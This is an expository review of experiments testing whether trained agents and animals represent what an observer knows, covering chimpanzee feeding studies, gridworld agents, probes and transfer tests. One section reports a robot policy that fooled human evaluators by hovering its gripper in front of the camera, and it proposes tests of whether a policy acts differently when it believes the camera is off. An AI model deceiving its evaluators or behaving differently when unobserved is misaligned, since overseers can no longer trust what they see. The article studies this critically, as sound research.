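# Experimental tests of whether a trained agent represents what an observer knows

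## What it means to represent what an observer knows, and why success does not show it

A low-ranking chimpanzee competing for food with a dominant one tends to take the piece that the dominant cannot see and leave the piece that both can see. The chimpanzee may know what its rival can see, or it may be following a simpler habit, such as keeping away from whatever the dominant is facing, which would often lead to the same choice. Psychologists have argued over cases like this since the late 1970s. AI researchers now face the same problem with trained agents, programs that learned their behaviour from rewards or from text and that sometimes hide, compete or mislead very well.

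The *observer* is the other party in such a task, such as a competitor, a human evaluator or a character in a story, whose sight or knowledge affects which action is best for the agent. A *cue* is something directly available to the agent, such as the direction the observer faces, that correlates with what the observer knows. The experiments try to distinguish agents that represent the observer's knowledge from agents that respond only to cues. Most of the designs are based on two older tests, one for chimpanzees and one for children.

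### Competitive feeding

The chimpanzee test is competitive feeding, in which a subordinate does best by taking food that a dominant competitor has not seen or has lost track of. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) kept the two animals in rooms on either side of a middle room, where they put two pieces of food. Dominants took almost all the food they could see and reach. When a small barrier blocked the dominant's view of one piece, subordinates went for that piece much more often than for the one in the open.

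The subordinate may have waited to see where the dominant was heading and gone elsewhere. To rule this out, the experimenters gave the subordinate a head start, so that it had to choose before the dominant came in, and it still preferred the hidden piece. Canteloup (2016) recounts in *Do Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) perceive what conspecifics do and do not see?* that capuchin monkeys also preferred the hidden piece when both animals entered together, but did not approach it first when the subordinate had a head start. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later found the chimpanzees' preference again, but only in some layouts of the room.

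Another control used glass instead of an opaque barrier, or at any rate something transparent. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, reports that the preference for the piece behind the barrier then disappeared, although these chimpanzees had never competed around transparent barriers before. A habit of going for food behind barriers would have kept the preference alive. (The evidence is the absence of an effect in ten animals, which is weaker than a positive result would be.)

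All of this concerns what the dominant can see now. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, moved the question into the past. They placed a single piece of food on the subordinate's side of one of two opaque bags. The subordinate watched everything, and only the dominant's view varied:

- In the uninformed condition the dominant's door stayed shut while the experimenter placed the food. An *uninformed* observer never saw the event.
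- In the misinformed condition the dominant watched the food go behind one bag, then its door closed, and after 5 to 10 seconds the experimenter moved the food behind the other bag. A *misinformed* observer saw an earlier state and now holds a false belief.
- Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched the whole procedure.

Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants, and each pairing went through every condition four times. The dominant's door was shut at the moment of choice in all conditions, so the subordinate saw the same thing each time. Subordinates obtained significantly more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching controls (p < 0.01 for both). Their performance did not change over the four sessions, which counts against learning during the test. On a second measure, subordinates held back from the food more often when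 the dominant was informed, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the uninformed condition, not the misinformed one (p = 0.109).

A dominant that watches food being placed might intimidate the subordinate, which would explain the result for uninformed dominants without assuming that the subordinate represents what the dominant knows. The misinformed condition helped test this explanation. The dominant watched the first placement in both that condition and its control, so intimidation should have been equal.

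A simple cue still fits all four conditions: whether the dominant's door was open when the food reached its final place. The second experiment held this cue constant by keeping the door open during the hiding in both cases. One dominant watched the hiding, and during a 90-second pause the experimenters either left that animal in place or replaced it with another that had seen nothing. The eight subordinates took more food when the dominant had been replaced (p < 0.01). A defender of cues can still account for this result with a more elaborate rule, that subordinates respond to whether *this individual* stood at the open door when the food went into place.

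A third experiment used two pieces of food, only one of which the dominant could locate from what it had seen. Subordinates showed no preference for the other piece. Many dominants had begun to follow the subordinate, doing so in 34% of trials overall, which made their own knowledge of the food's location irrelevant. Hare and colleagues attribute the result to this change in the competition, and perhaps to the difficulty of tracking two events, rather than to a missing skill. Their explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The evidence in these experiments that chimpanzees use what a rival saw in the past therefore comes from the two that used a single piece of food.

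### The false-belief test

In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the capacity to infer the mental states of others. Commentators proposed the false-belief test as a criterion, and Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave it to children in 1983. In the usual version, now known as the Sally-Anne task, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. The child has to say where the character will look for it. The correct answer is where she left it, so a child who answers from its own knowledge of the object's location gets it wrong.

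Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, point out that the clearest versions of the task rely on language and test belief, a more advanced state than seeing, so the task is a poor criterion for the dispute about animals. Language is no obstacle for a program that reads and writes text, and many experimenters have used the task to test such programs.

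The misinformed condition of competitive feeding resembles the Sally-Anne task, as Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) observe in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*. It is less demanding, though, because with one piece of food the subordinate does well if it registers that the dominant missed the last move. It doesn't need to work out where the dominant now expects the food to be, whereas a child answering the Sally-Anne question has to name the place where Sally expects the object to be.

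### Penn and Povinelli's objection

In *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...* (2007), Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued that the existing experiments did not support the claims made for them. Penn and Povinelli's definition, as Michelson and colleagues summarise it, treats theory of mind as a function, f_ToM, with which one agent infers another's mental state using only what it perceives itself. The definition leaves open how a brain or a program might carry out the function. To count as evidence of theory of mind, behaviour must show that the subject needed such a function in addition to its other cognitive abilities. By this standard, they concluded, competitive feeding experiments do not detect theory of mind.

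Their reason seems to be that a subordinate cannot observe what the dominant knows. It has only doors, barriers, postures and a memory of who was present. An f_ToM would turn these into "the dominant knows where the food is", and a further step would turn that into "stay away". A rule that goes straight from the door and the posture to "stay away" would produce the same behaviour without the middle step. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (2024) gives an example of such a rule, which is that the other will approach the item if her eyes are open and her body points towards it.

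Even behaviour that depends on remembering who watched does not show that an animal represents what the observer knows. Western scrub-jays hide their food again if a competitor watched them hide it, and they keep track of which competitor watched. Michelson and colleagues note that a record of where each competitor's head once pointed would be enough for this. The jays could therefore be using a remembered cue about a particular competitor.

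Behaviour can never meet the demand for necessity if that demand is taken strictly. Whatever f_ToM computes, it computes from perceptions, so a long enough list of rules about perceptions can always reproduce the result. The objection has force when a subject could plausibly have learned such rules from its experience. Experimenters know how a trained agent was trained, so they can say fairly exactly which rules it could plausibly have learned.

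### Three rival explanations

Write o for everything the agent perceives up to the moment of choice, including what it remembers. Let K(o) be 1 if the observer knows where the food is and 0 if not, assuming that o contains enough to settle the matter. Let c(o) be a cue with the same two values, for instance 1 if the observer faces the food. A *policy* is the learned rule that maps what an agent perceives to what it does. Let g be the last step of the policy, from a 1 to "leave the food" and from a 0 to "take it". Two policies are then possible:

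π_c(o) = g(c(o)), which follows the cue, and

π_K(o) = g(K(o)), which follows the observer's knowledge.

Wherever c(o) = K(o), both policies choose the same action and earn the same reward, so a test made up only of such situations cannot distinguish them. If the cue also matched the observer's knowledge in every training episode, training rewarded both policies equally. A high average score does not rule out the cue policy either. If c and K disagree in a fraction ε of the test scenes, the cue policy still acts correctly in the remaining 1 − ε. An agent that follows the cue can therefore score 95% on a test where c and K disagree in one scene in twenty.

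Three competing explanations could account for an agent's success in these experiments. The agent may follow a *single-cue rule*, responding to one cue that matched the observer's knowledge in training. It may use *task-specific computation*, working out the right relation, such as line of sight to the food, but only within the one decision it learned. Or it may have a *reusable observer model*, an internal variable that represents what an observer knows, which the agent can set from many kinds of evidence and use in many decisions.

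The last of these is close to the psychologist Andrew Whiten's idea of an "intervening variable", which Bugnyar and colleagues consider the closest to a criterion that both sides of the animal debate could accept. Call attributes its appeal to parsimony. If m kinds of evidence bear on what an observer knows and n decisions depend on it, an agent needs m × n links to connect each kind of evidence to each decision separately, but only m + n if it routes everything through one variable. With five kinds of evidence and four decisions, that is 20 links against 9. An agent can have such a variable without grasping what seeing is like for the observer. Whiten thinks that chimpanzees may attribute knowledge in that richer sense, while Call prefers an account in which they have a notion of seeing without insight into the experience.

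### A worked example

Suppose the observer learns where the food is only by seeing it now. There are four possible scenes, since the observer either faces the food or faces away, and an opaque barrier either stands between them or does not.

| Scene | Observer faces food | Opaque barrier between | K(o) | "Facing" rule | Line of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | leave | leave |
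| B | yes | yes | 0 | **leave** | **take** |
| C | no | no | 0 | take | take |
| D | no | yes | 0 | take | take |

Only scene B separates the facing rule from line of sight. An agent trained only on A and C, which have no barriers, can earn full reward with either policy. If all four scenes are equally common in the test, an agent that follows the facing rule still scores 75%.

Chimpanzees have failed a test similar to scene B. In experiments by Povinelli and Timothy Eddy in 1996, which Hare and colleagues summarise, chimpanzees begged from a person who faced them rather than from one with her back turned. When one of the two had a bucket over her head, the chimpanzees showed no preference. A rule about which way the body faces predicts both results.

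Scene C is needed to detect a different rule, "take the food if there is a barrier". That rule gives the right action in A, B and D and fails only in C, where the observer has an open view but looks the other way. An agent following it would pass a test that omits C. So a design needs both B and C, with a separate score for each.

An agent could also combine the two cues, leaving the food if the observer faces it *and* no barrier stands between them, and taking it otherwise. In these four scenes, the combined rule leads to the same choices as a rule based on line of sight. With a transparent barrier the choices would differ, because an agent following the combined rule would take the food even though the observer can see it. This is why the transparent barrier in the chimpanzee experiments is informative.

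More scenes of this kind cannot distinguish task-specific computation from a reusable observer model. Let V(o) be the line of sight that the agent computes inside the feeding decision, and M(o) the value of a reusable variable. In every feeding scene V(o) = M(o), because both are correct, so g(V(o)) = g(M(o)) and the agent takes or leaves the same food. If an experimenter adds glass, mirrors or a dozen barriers, V and M change together. They differ only outside the task. A reusable variable would also change if a third party told the observer where the food was, and it would guide other decisions, such as whether a lie to that observer could work. Without tests of these differences, the experimenter has to examine the agent's internal computation.

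### From animals to trained agents

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Michelson and colleagues rebuilt competitive feeding for such agents as Standoff, a gridworld, which is a simple environment of square cells. The dominant competitor is a scripted character that remembers where it saw food. Simple strategies can work here too. In a version with n boxes and two treats of different sizes, the designers had to make the larger treat worth more than n times the smaller one. Otherwise, always going for the smaller treat and ignoring the competitor could become a good strategy.

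A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions. In tests of language models, the observers are often characters in a story and the cues are words. A phrase such as "while she was away" may accompany a false belief in most of the stories in the training text, and the model can then use it as a cue, just as an agent can use a closed door.

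In an earlier survey, *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (2021), Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues warned that it is easy to design a test that appears to measure theory of mind but that subjects can pass using simple perceptual cues. They also saw an advantage in studying artificial agents, because experimenters can record exactly what the agent perceived and study its whole course of training, and can do neither with a chimpanzee. Michelson (2023) argues in *Theory of Mind* that careful tasks and controls are still needed as long as researchers measure only behaviour. With a neural network, researchers can measure more than behaviour.

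*Activations* are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from those numbers, such as whether the observer has seen the food. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations, which shifts many of them at once by set amounts, to see whether behaviour changes. In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another. For example, they might copy them from a run in which the observer saw the food into one in which it did not, and check whether the agent now acts as if the observer had seen it. *Ablation* is a cruder method that removes, randomises or replaces part of the agent or its input to see what fails.

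### Which design separates which explanations

A test that changes what the observer can see while keeping the cue fixed, as scene B does, distinguishes a single-cue rule from any policy that computes line of sight. It cannot show whether that policy is specific to the task or uses a reusable model of the observer.

Transfer tests address that remaining pair. They use *held-out conditions*, a kind of test condition absent from training, with new observers, new evidence or new decisions. Penn and Povinelli proposed one such design, a systematic version of competitive feeding. Karg (2015) adapted another, the goggles test, for chimpanzees from work with infants. In this test, the subject first learns from its own experience which eye coverings block sight. Successful transfer favours a reusable observer model only to the extent that no familiar cue carries over into the new condition. Failure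 may mean only that the agent could not cope with an unfamiliar scene.

Ablation can help answer either question, depending on what the experimenter removes. Blanking out the barrier disrupts a line-of-sight computation but doesn't affect a rule based on which way the observer faces. If disabling an internal part makes several decisions about the observer fail together while unrelated skills survive, that suggests a reusable observer model. If only the feeding decision is damaged, task-specific computation is a better fit.

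A probe shows that information about the observer is present in the network. If it decodes K correctly in scenes where K and the cue disagree, the network encodes more than the cue, but the policy may not use that extra information. Steering and interchange interventions test whether it does. If changing the activations makes the agent treat an informed observer as uninformed in one task, the variable drives that decision, but a task-specific computation could still explain the result. If the agent has a reusable model of the observer, the same change should also shift other decisions that depend on what that observer knows.

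## Varying what an observer can see in tests of reinforcement learning agents

Competitive feeding is easy to turn into a reinforcement learning task because the experimenter can write the dominant's response into the reward. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020; preprint 2019) did this in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using one piece of food and a stationary dominant.

### The gridworld and the four agents

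At the start of each episode, the subordinate stands in the leftmost column of a grid, facing right. The simulator puts the dominant and the food in different cells of a 5 × 5 area. The dominant faces one of four directions and has a 180-degree field of view. Only the subordinate acts. It receives +1000 for eating food that the dominant cannot see, −1000 for eating food that the dominant can see, and −0.1 for every time step. The episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so a subordinate that never eats loses at most 10 points.

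The subordinate receives several grids of zeros and ones, which mark where the dominant and the food are and which cells the subordinate can currently see. It also receives a code for the direction the dominant faces, but no input indicates whether the dominant sees the food. The subordinate's network includes an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one step to the next, so the subordinate can remember the dominant after turning away.

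Labash and colleagues mainly wanted to know which input format makes the task easier to learn. *Allocentric* vision gives positions on a fixed map, as a camera on the ceiling would. *Egocentric* vision gives positions relative to the subordinate, so the scene rotates when the subordinate turns. Actions were also either allocentric (north, south, east and west) or egocentric (forward, backward, left and right). The researchers trained agents with each of the four combinations for 20 million steps.

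The researchers then started each agent from every possible layout and counted its choices. The agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions took the food in 93.38% of the layouts where the dominant could not see it, and avoided it in 99.3% of the layouts where the dominant could see it. For the fully allocentric agent, these figures were 78.49% and 95.89%, and the agent with allocentric vision and egocentric actions did about as well. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions did by far the worst, taking only 32.59% of the food that the dominant could not see.

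In their April 2020 preprint, Labash and colleagues attributed that last figure, 32.59%, to the agent with allocentric vision and actions, just after giving 78.49% for the same agent. In the published version, they attributed it to the agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions. This must be correct, because they reported in both versions that this combination failed to learn the task.

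The avoidance scores mean little without the scores for unseen food, since an agent that never eats avoids all the food the dominant can see. Taking unseen food is also harder for a reason unrelated to the observer. The agent has to decide correctly and then reach the food, whereas it can avoid food simply by failing to reach it.

### Which explanations the scores exclude

Without obstacles, three facts determine whether the dominant sees the food: the dominant's position d, the direction u in which it faces, and the food's position f. The dominant sees the food if

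u · (f − d) ≥ 0,

which means that the food lies in the half of the grid in front of it. (Cells exactly level with the dominant may or may not count as seen, but the argument below works either way.)

Counting the layouts shows how well a simpler rule could do. The dominant can occupy 25 cells, the food the other 24, and the dominant can face four ways, which makes 2,400 scenes. The egocentric subordinate can start from 11 cells, so there are 26,400 layouts, the number that Labash and colleagues report. A policy that uses only the direction the dominant faces can guess right at most 58% of the time, because the food is ahead of the dominant in 5/12 of the scenes, behind it in 5/12 and level with it in 1/6. A policy that uses both positions but ignores the direction can also reach 58%. One that uses the direction and one of the two positions can reach 77%.

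The fully egocentric agent acted correctly in 96 to 97% of all layouts, and the fully allocentric agent in 86 to 89%. Both must therefore have combined all three facts rather than using only the observer's direction.

The agents may have used the facing rule from the worked example, which is correct whenever the grid has no obstacles. The trained networks could not be tested on a scene with a barrier, like scene B, because none of their input grids marks obstacles. An experimenter would have to add an input grid for obstacles and, before the test, train the agent with obstacles in some other role, such as walls that block its own path or view. This is feasible because the simulator that Labash and colleagues used can handle obstacles.

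The network could also have memorised the answers, because the test used the same 2,400 scenes as training. Training lasted at least 200,000 episodes, so if the simulator drew layouts evenly, each scene came up more than 80 times on average. A table of 2,400 memorised answers would have passed the test, although nothing in the results suggests that the network worked this way.

Task-specific computation could explain all of the study's results. A reusable model of the observer could explain them too, but the training gave no advantage to developing one. There was only one observer, one kind of evidence and one decision, so a shared variable would not have reduced the number of links needed between evidence and decision.

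### Judging visibility without having to act

Labash and colleagues also trained the network, without its LSTM, by *supervised learning*, in which the network receives the correct answer for each example. Its task was to classify starting layouts by whether the dominant could see the food. Allocentric vision now worked better than egocentric vision, reversing the earlier order. With allocentric vision, the network exceeded 90% accuracy on held-back layouts after four passes through the training data and was nearly perfect after 20. With egocentric vision, it had reached only about 83% after 20 passes.

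They attribute the reversal to steering, which the full task also requires. An agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions can approach food straight ahead by moving forward. If its actions are instead north, south, east and west, it needs to know which way it is facing, and egocentric vision does not include that. The agent that took only 32.59% of the unseen food may therefore have lacked information about its own heading rather than about the dominant.

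The supervised result is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. Labash and colleagues trained on 80% of the layouts and validated on the other 20%. In the allocentric version, each scene occurs 13 times, once for every cell in which the subordinate can start, and the copies are nearly identical apart from that cell. If the split was random, almost every scene in the validation set also had copies in the training set. In the egocentric version, the whole picture shifts with the starting cell, so the copies look different from one another. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two encodings.

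The researchers then fitted a linear probe to each layer of the four reinforcement learning agents to predict whether the dominant saw the food. The probe was reliable in three of the four, which is unsurprising because the reward depended on this fact. Accuracy rose through the layers, was high around the LSTM and fell slightly towards the output. Only one agent had learned the task well, so at least two carried the information and still made many mistakes. This again suggests that steering was the difficulty.

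### "Level 0" perspective taking

Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, which concerns whether another individual knows about an object, from level 2, which also concerns how the object looks to that individual. Children and chimpanzees solve level 1 tasks without training on them. Labash and colleagues therefore placed their agents at "level 0", which they defined as reaching level 1 behaviour after extensive training. The label describes how the agents acquired the behaviour and leaves open which computation produces it.

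The published version is more cautious than the preprint about what the agents compute. Labash and colleagues added that the agents "used more simple cues" and probably did not reconstruct the dominant's view, because the only part of that view that affected the reward was whether it contained the food. They also considered the objection that the agents had learned a coordinate transformation instead of true perspective taking, and answered that such transformations also support basic perspective taking in mammalian brains. This is a reasonable defence of the word "perspective", but a coordinate transformation within a single decision is still task-specific computation. One extension they proposed was a task that depends on what the observer saw in the past, which Standoff later included.

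### The robot hand and the evaluator's camera

In the gridworld a formula decided what the observer could see. In another well-known case the observer was a person watching video. Paul Christiano and colleagues described the training method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

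e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, while new comparisons keep correcting the reward model. For the simulated robots in the paper, evaluators were instructed to judge only events they "actually witness in the clip". Anything that happened out of view could affect the reward only through what evaluators came to believe from the clip.

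OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The post presents this as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators". The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The paper that the post accompanies does not mention the robot.

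The post reports no test of whether the policy represented the evaluator's view, and the behaviour does not require it to. If the camera stayed in one place, holding the gripper at a particular spot beside the object earned the same reward as holding it on the line from the camera to the object. The early policy moved more or less at random, and evaluators would have preferred clips in which the hand happened to overlap the object on screen. Training could then have strengthened this behaviour without giving the policy any information about the camera. The white lines don't settle the question either, because they changed the evaluators' judgements and so the reward, and any policy would have changed with further training on that reward.

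### What moving the camera would show

If the gripper hovers 10 cm in front of the object and the experimenter swings the camera 30 degrees around the object, the gripper's original position is now 10 × sin 30° = 5 cm from the new line of sight. An agent that still moves the gripper to that position will miss the line by 5 cm, while one that adjusts to the camera will miss it by almost nothing.

This measurement would probably have been useless with the original policy. If none of the policy's inputs depended on the camera's position, moving the camera would not change them, so the policy's behavior would stay the same. Adding the camera's coordinates to the inputs would not help immediately, because the network would not have learned to use them.

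A better design trains a new policy with the camera in many places and gives it the camera's coordinates each time. A lamp always stands beside the camera, and the policy receives the lamp's position too. During training, the policy can earn the same reward by relying on either position. For the test, the experimenter moves the camera and leaves the lamp behind. The policy is "told" if it receives the camera's new coordinates, and "not told" if it still receives the old ones.

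| Test | Single-cue rule (follow the lamp) | Task-specific computation | Reusable observer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining, not told | old line | old line | old line |
| Before retraining, told | old line | new line | new line |
| After retraining, told | new line | new line | new line |
| After retraining, not told, camera moved every episode | cannot follow the camera | cannot follow the camera | cannot follow the camera |

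Only the second row distinguishes between any of the explanations. When the policy isn't given the camera's position, the hand can follow the camera only if that position has leaked into some other input. Retraining hides the difference because the reward penalises the lamp rule, and the policy learns one that works instead. In the last row, the policy does best with behaviour that looks right from many angles, and the most obvious candidate is actually grasping the object.

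To separate the last two columns, the experimenter needs a second decision that depends on what the evaluator can see, such as where to put down a part the robot has broken. Suppose the policy learns, in the grasping task alone, that a red light means the camera is off. If it has a reusable observer model, it should put the broken part down as if nobody were watching whenever the red light is on. With task-specific computation, the light would affect only how it grasps. Failure to transfer would be weaker evidence than success, since the policy might have an observer model and still not connect the light to it in the second task.

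### Later agents that hide, and robots that infer another view

In hide-and-seek, what the observer can see matters throughout the chase. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a hider from camera images in a three-dimensional simulation, with a small reward for every step it survived and a penalty of −1 for capture. The seeker followed a fixed program. The researchers trained seven versions, changing the hider's speed, the seeker's search, the map or the reward, and then used a probe to predict from each network's activations whether the seeker could see the hider.

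In the version with random maps and a randomly searching seeker, the probe was right 95.00% of the time, against 71.17% for an untrained network. For a fast hider with an extra reward for staying out of sight, its accuracy was 63.17%, against 60.00% for an untrained network. Yet this hider often stayed out of the seeker's view and watched it from behind. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fast hider can rely on quick reactions and needs a less detailed representation. Their probe read only one set of features in the middle of the network, so the information may also have been elsewhere in it. They trained a new hider for each condition and did not test a trained hider against a seeker with a different field of view.

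*The SocialAI School* (2023) came closer to competitive feeding. A reinforcement learning agent was rewarded for eating an apple outside a peer's view, in rooms where objects could block that view. It did better than a control agent that could not perceive the peer, but worse than an agent with no peer to avoid. The agent evidently used some information about the peer, but the comparison does not show whether it used line of sight or a simpler cue.

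Other researchers have built a prediction of the observer's view into the system. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) used small physical robots and a matching simulation. Their hider predicts an image of what the seeker will see if the hider follows a given path. A second network uses that image to predict whether the seeker will catch the hider. On 1,000 new simulated examples, the capture predictions were right in 88.45% of cases. Accuracy fell to 76.61% when the system predicted the hider's own future view instead, and to 76.40% when it predicted capture without first predicting an image.

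The gain of about 12 points shows that predicting the seeker's view is useful, but it doesn't show that an agent would learn to do this from reward alone, because the system received the seeker's actual view as a training signal. The predicted image also contains the seeker's future position, so some of the gain may come from predicting where the seeker goes. The seeker followed the same program in all the examples.

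A robot-perception project did change the viewpoint after training, which caused one version of its system to fail. In *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023) wanted a robot to work out what a nearby person can see. They trained it on its own experience, pairing each of its positions and headings with the image its camera recorded there. At test time, they planned to enter the person's position and heading instead to get the person's view.

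In preliminary experiments, the network also received the robot's internal summary of what its camera was showing. That summary already contained the view the network had to produce, so the network learned to ignore the position and heading. When the researchers substituted the person's position and heading, the network could not produce the person's view. The researchers fixed this by splitting the work into two steps. The robot first generates a possible state of the whole scene, including parts it cannot see, and a separate network then draws that scene from a given position and heading. The description of the scene does not reveal where the viewer stands, so the second network has to use the position it receives.

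## Transfer to new observers and new states of knowledge

Chen and colleagues exposed the shortcut in their LEAPT network by entering a person's position in place of the robot's. Transfer tests check for similar shortcuts in agents that must account for an observer. They use held-out conditions where a cue that was reliable in training no longer matches what the observer knows. A reusable observer model should still work in these conditions.

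A cue policy should fail predictably in new scenes. An agent that takes the food whenever the observer faces away will keep doing so, even when it is the wrong choice. If an agent instead can't cope with unfamiliar scenes, it should make many kinds of errors. Experimenters can therefore learn more from a failure if they work out beforehand what each plausible cue policy would do.

### How much each kind of transfer can rule out

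| What is new in the test | Example | Simpler policy that could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Observer and food stand in a new combination of cells | Filling in between memorised scenes |
| State of knowledge | An agent trained with informed observers meets a misinformed one | A rule about a wall or door that happened to be closed |
| The observer's senses | The new observer sees two cells ahead instead of four | A distance cutoff, adjusted to each observer's past behaviour |
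| Evidence that the observer cannot see | The agent knows only from its own experience that a visor is opaque | A rule about lines of sight that takes in the visor's learned property |

New layouts are the weakest test, since they may be near-copies of training layouts, as many of Labash and colleagues' probably were. A new state of knowledge is a stronger test, because the right action may be one that the agent has never had to take with an observer present. A new observer with different senses can change the right action in the same scene, so a rule based on the scene alone is not enough.

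The last row is the most demanding. The agent has never seen another individual in that situation, so nothing it has seen others do can help. The ranking is only rough, though. An agent might adjust to a short-sighted observer but still fail with a misinformed one, where it also needs memory.

### The goggles test

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test of this last kind in 1998, and Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through only one pair. Two people then put on one pair each, and the chimpanzee can beg for food from either. If it uses its own experience to work out what they can see, it should choose the person wearing the see-through pair.

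The test addresses Penn and Povinelli's objection. A chimpanzee may have learned many rules about how people behave when their backs are turned or their eyes are closed, but it has never watched anyone wear these goggles. In its experience, the colour of the rims has predicted only its own ability to see.

Vonk and Povinelli ran a version with buckets that had see-through or opaque visors, and their chimpanzees showed no preference for the person who could see. Human infants did better in a study by Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks, who gave 18-month-olds either an opaque blindfold or a trick one they could see through. When an adult then put on the blindfold and turned towards an object, infants who had been given the opaque one followed her gaze less than the others did.

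*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) adapted the infant study for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each chimpanzee spent eight minutes a day with a mask that was either opaque or made of fly screen. The experimenter then held the mask to her face and turned towards one of two toys for seven seconds. The chimpanzees looked at the correct toy in about 60% of trials in both conditions, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.913). Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow head turns too quickly and automatically for this response to reveal what they infer about sight.

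In their second experiment, the chimpanzee competed with an experimenter who sat behind two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw the chimpanzee's hand in a box. During training, both lids were transparent and she turned towards one box, so the chimpanzee only had to choose the other. Eighteen of 19 chimpanzees reached the criterion of at least 10 correct choices out of 12 in two consecutive sessions. In the test, she faced the middle, so the chimpanzee could not use her posture as a cue.

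One lid was now opaque and the other was a screen. The chimpanzee could see through the screen when the lids were open. When they were closed, both looked opaque from its side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen from hers. Chimpanzees took food from the opaque box in about 56% of trials, or 13 or 14 times in 24 trials compared with 12 by chance. This rate was above chance (p = 0.036) and above their rate in a control without the experimenter at the boxes (p = 0.01).

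The effect was no larger when the second lid was plainly transparent, so the chimpanzees may have struggled with the game itself rather than with using past experience. Only choosing the opaque box was rewarded in these trials, so they could also have learned to prefer it during the test, perhaps by using a coloured frame as a cue. Karg and colleagues checked for this and found no improvement between sessions, but with an effect this small, gradual learning would be hard to detect.

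Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with a false-belief test. They gave 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans experience with a cloth barrier, which was opaque for 23 of them and see-through for the other 24. From a distance the two barriers looked identical. All the apes then watched the same video:

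1. A person in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while an actor watches.
2. The actor goes behind the barrier.
3. The costumed figure moves the object to the other box, then takes it away altogether.
4. The actor comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

An ape that knows the barrier as opaque should expect the actor to search the original box. An ape that knows it as see-through has no reason to expect a search in either. Kano and colleagues measured this with a looking score,

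(t₁ − t₂) / (t₁ + t₂),

where t₁ is the time spent looking at the original box and t₂ the time spent looking at the other. The 30 apes that looked at either box gave a usable score. Those that knew the barrier as opaque had a higher score than the others (p = 0.033) and a score above zero (p = 0.019). The scores of those that knew it as see-through did not differ significantly from zero. The apes' first looks showed no difference between the groups (p = 0.46).

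This is moderate evidence at best. Seventeen apes contributed no looking score, and only one of the two measures showed the effect. Correcting for testing two measures would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the comparison between the groups does not meet. However, Kano and colleagues prefer the looking score because it has given more consistent results than first looks in other studies.

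Results from other species are mixed. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar and colleagues found that when ravens heard other ravens, they guarded hidden food if a peephole was open but not if it was closed. The researchers believe the ravens generalised from their own experience of looking. The dogs in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* did not make this kind of inference.

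### The line-of-sight reply

Even a perfect score on the goggles test would not prove that an animal attributes experience to the other. Kano and colleagues describe how it could pass by learning from its own encounter with the barrier that the barrier blocks lines of sight. It could then apply a rule it already had, that others search where they last had an unblocked line to the object. More directly still, the animal could predict what the other will do from its own blocked view, as in "when I was behind that, I missed what happened, so it will too".

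Meltzoff and Brooks answer that the subject must at least learn how the object affects itself and apply this to someone else. Karg and colleagues add that their chimpanzees may have had to imagine how the closed screen looked from the experimenter's side. Kano and colleagues also cite another study, in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, as evidence that seeing can matter to chimpanzees separately from the line of gaze.

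The reply is less damaging to the idea of a reusable observer model, because such a model doesn't require any grasp of what seeing is like. A subject that learns from its own experience that a barrier blocks sight, and then uses this to predict someone else's behavior, has set the relevant variable with a new kind of evidence. A reusable model must also inform several decisions, and Karg and colleagues found some evidence against this in chimpanzees. All but one of the chimpanzees in their competitive experiment had already taken part in their gaze experiment, yet the group used what it knew about screens when stealing food but not when following gaze. The objects differed between the experiments, and gaze following may be automatic, but success in both would have been more likely if a single variable had informed both decisions.

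### A goggles test for a trained agent

Labash and colleagues did not give their agents the goggles test, and the work on ToMnet and Standoff, described below, did not use it either. Michelson and colleagues (2022) excluded it from Standoff because it depends on learning from very few examples. The LEAPT robot used its own camera experience to work out a person's view, but its designers hand-coded the step from the robot's view to the person's.

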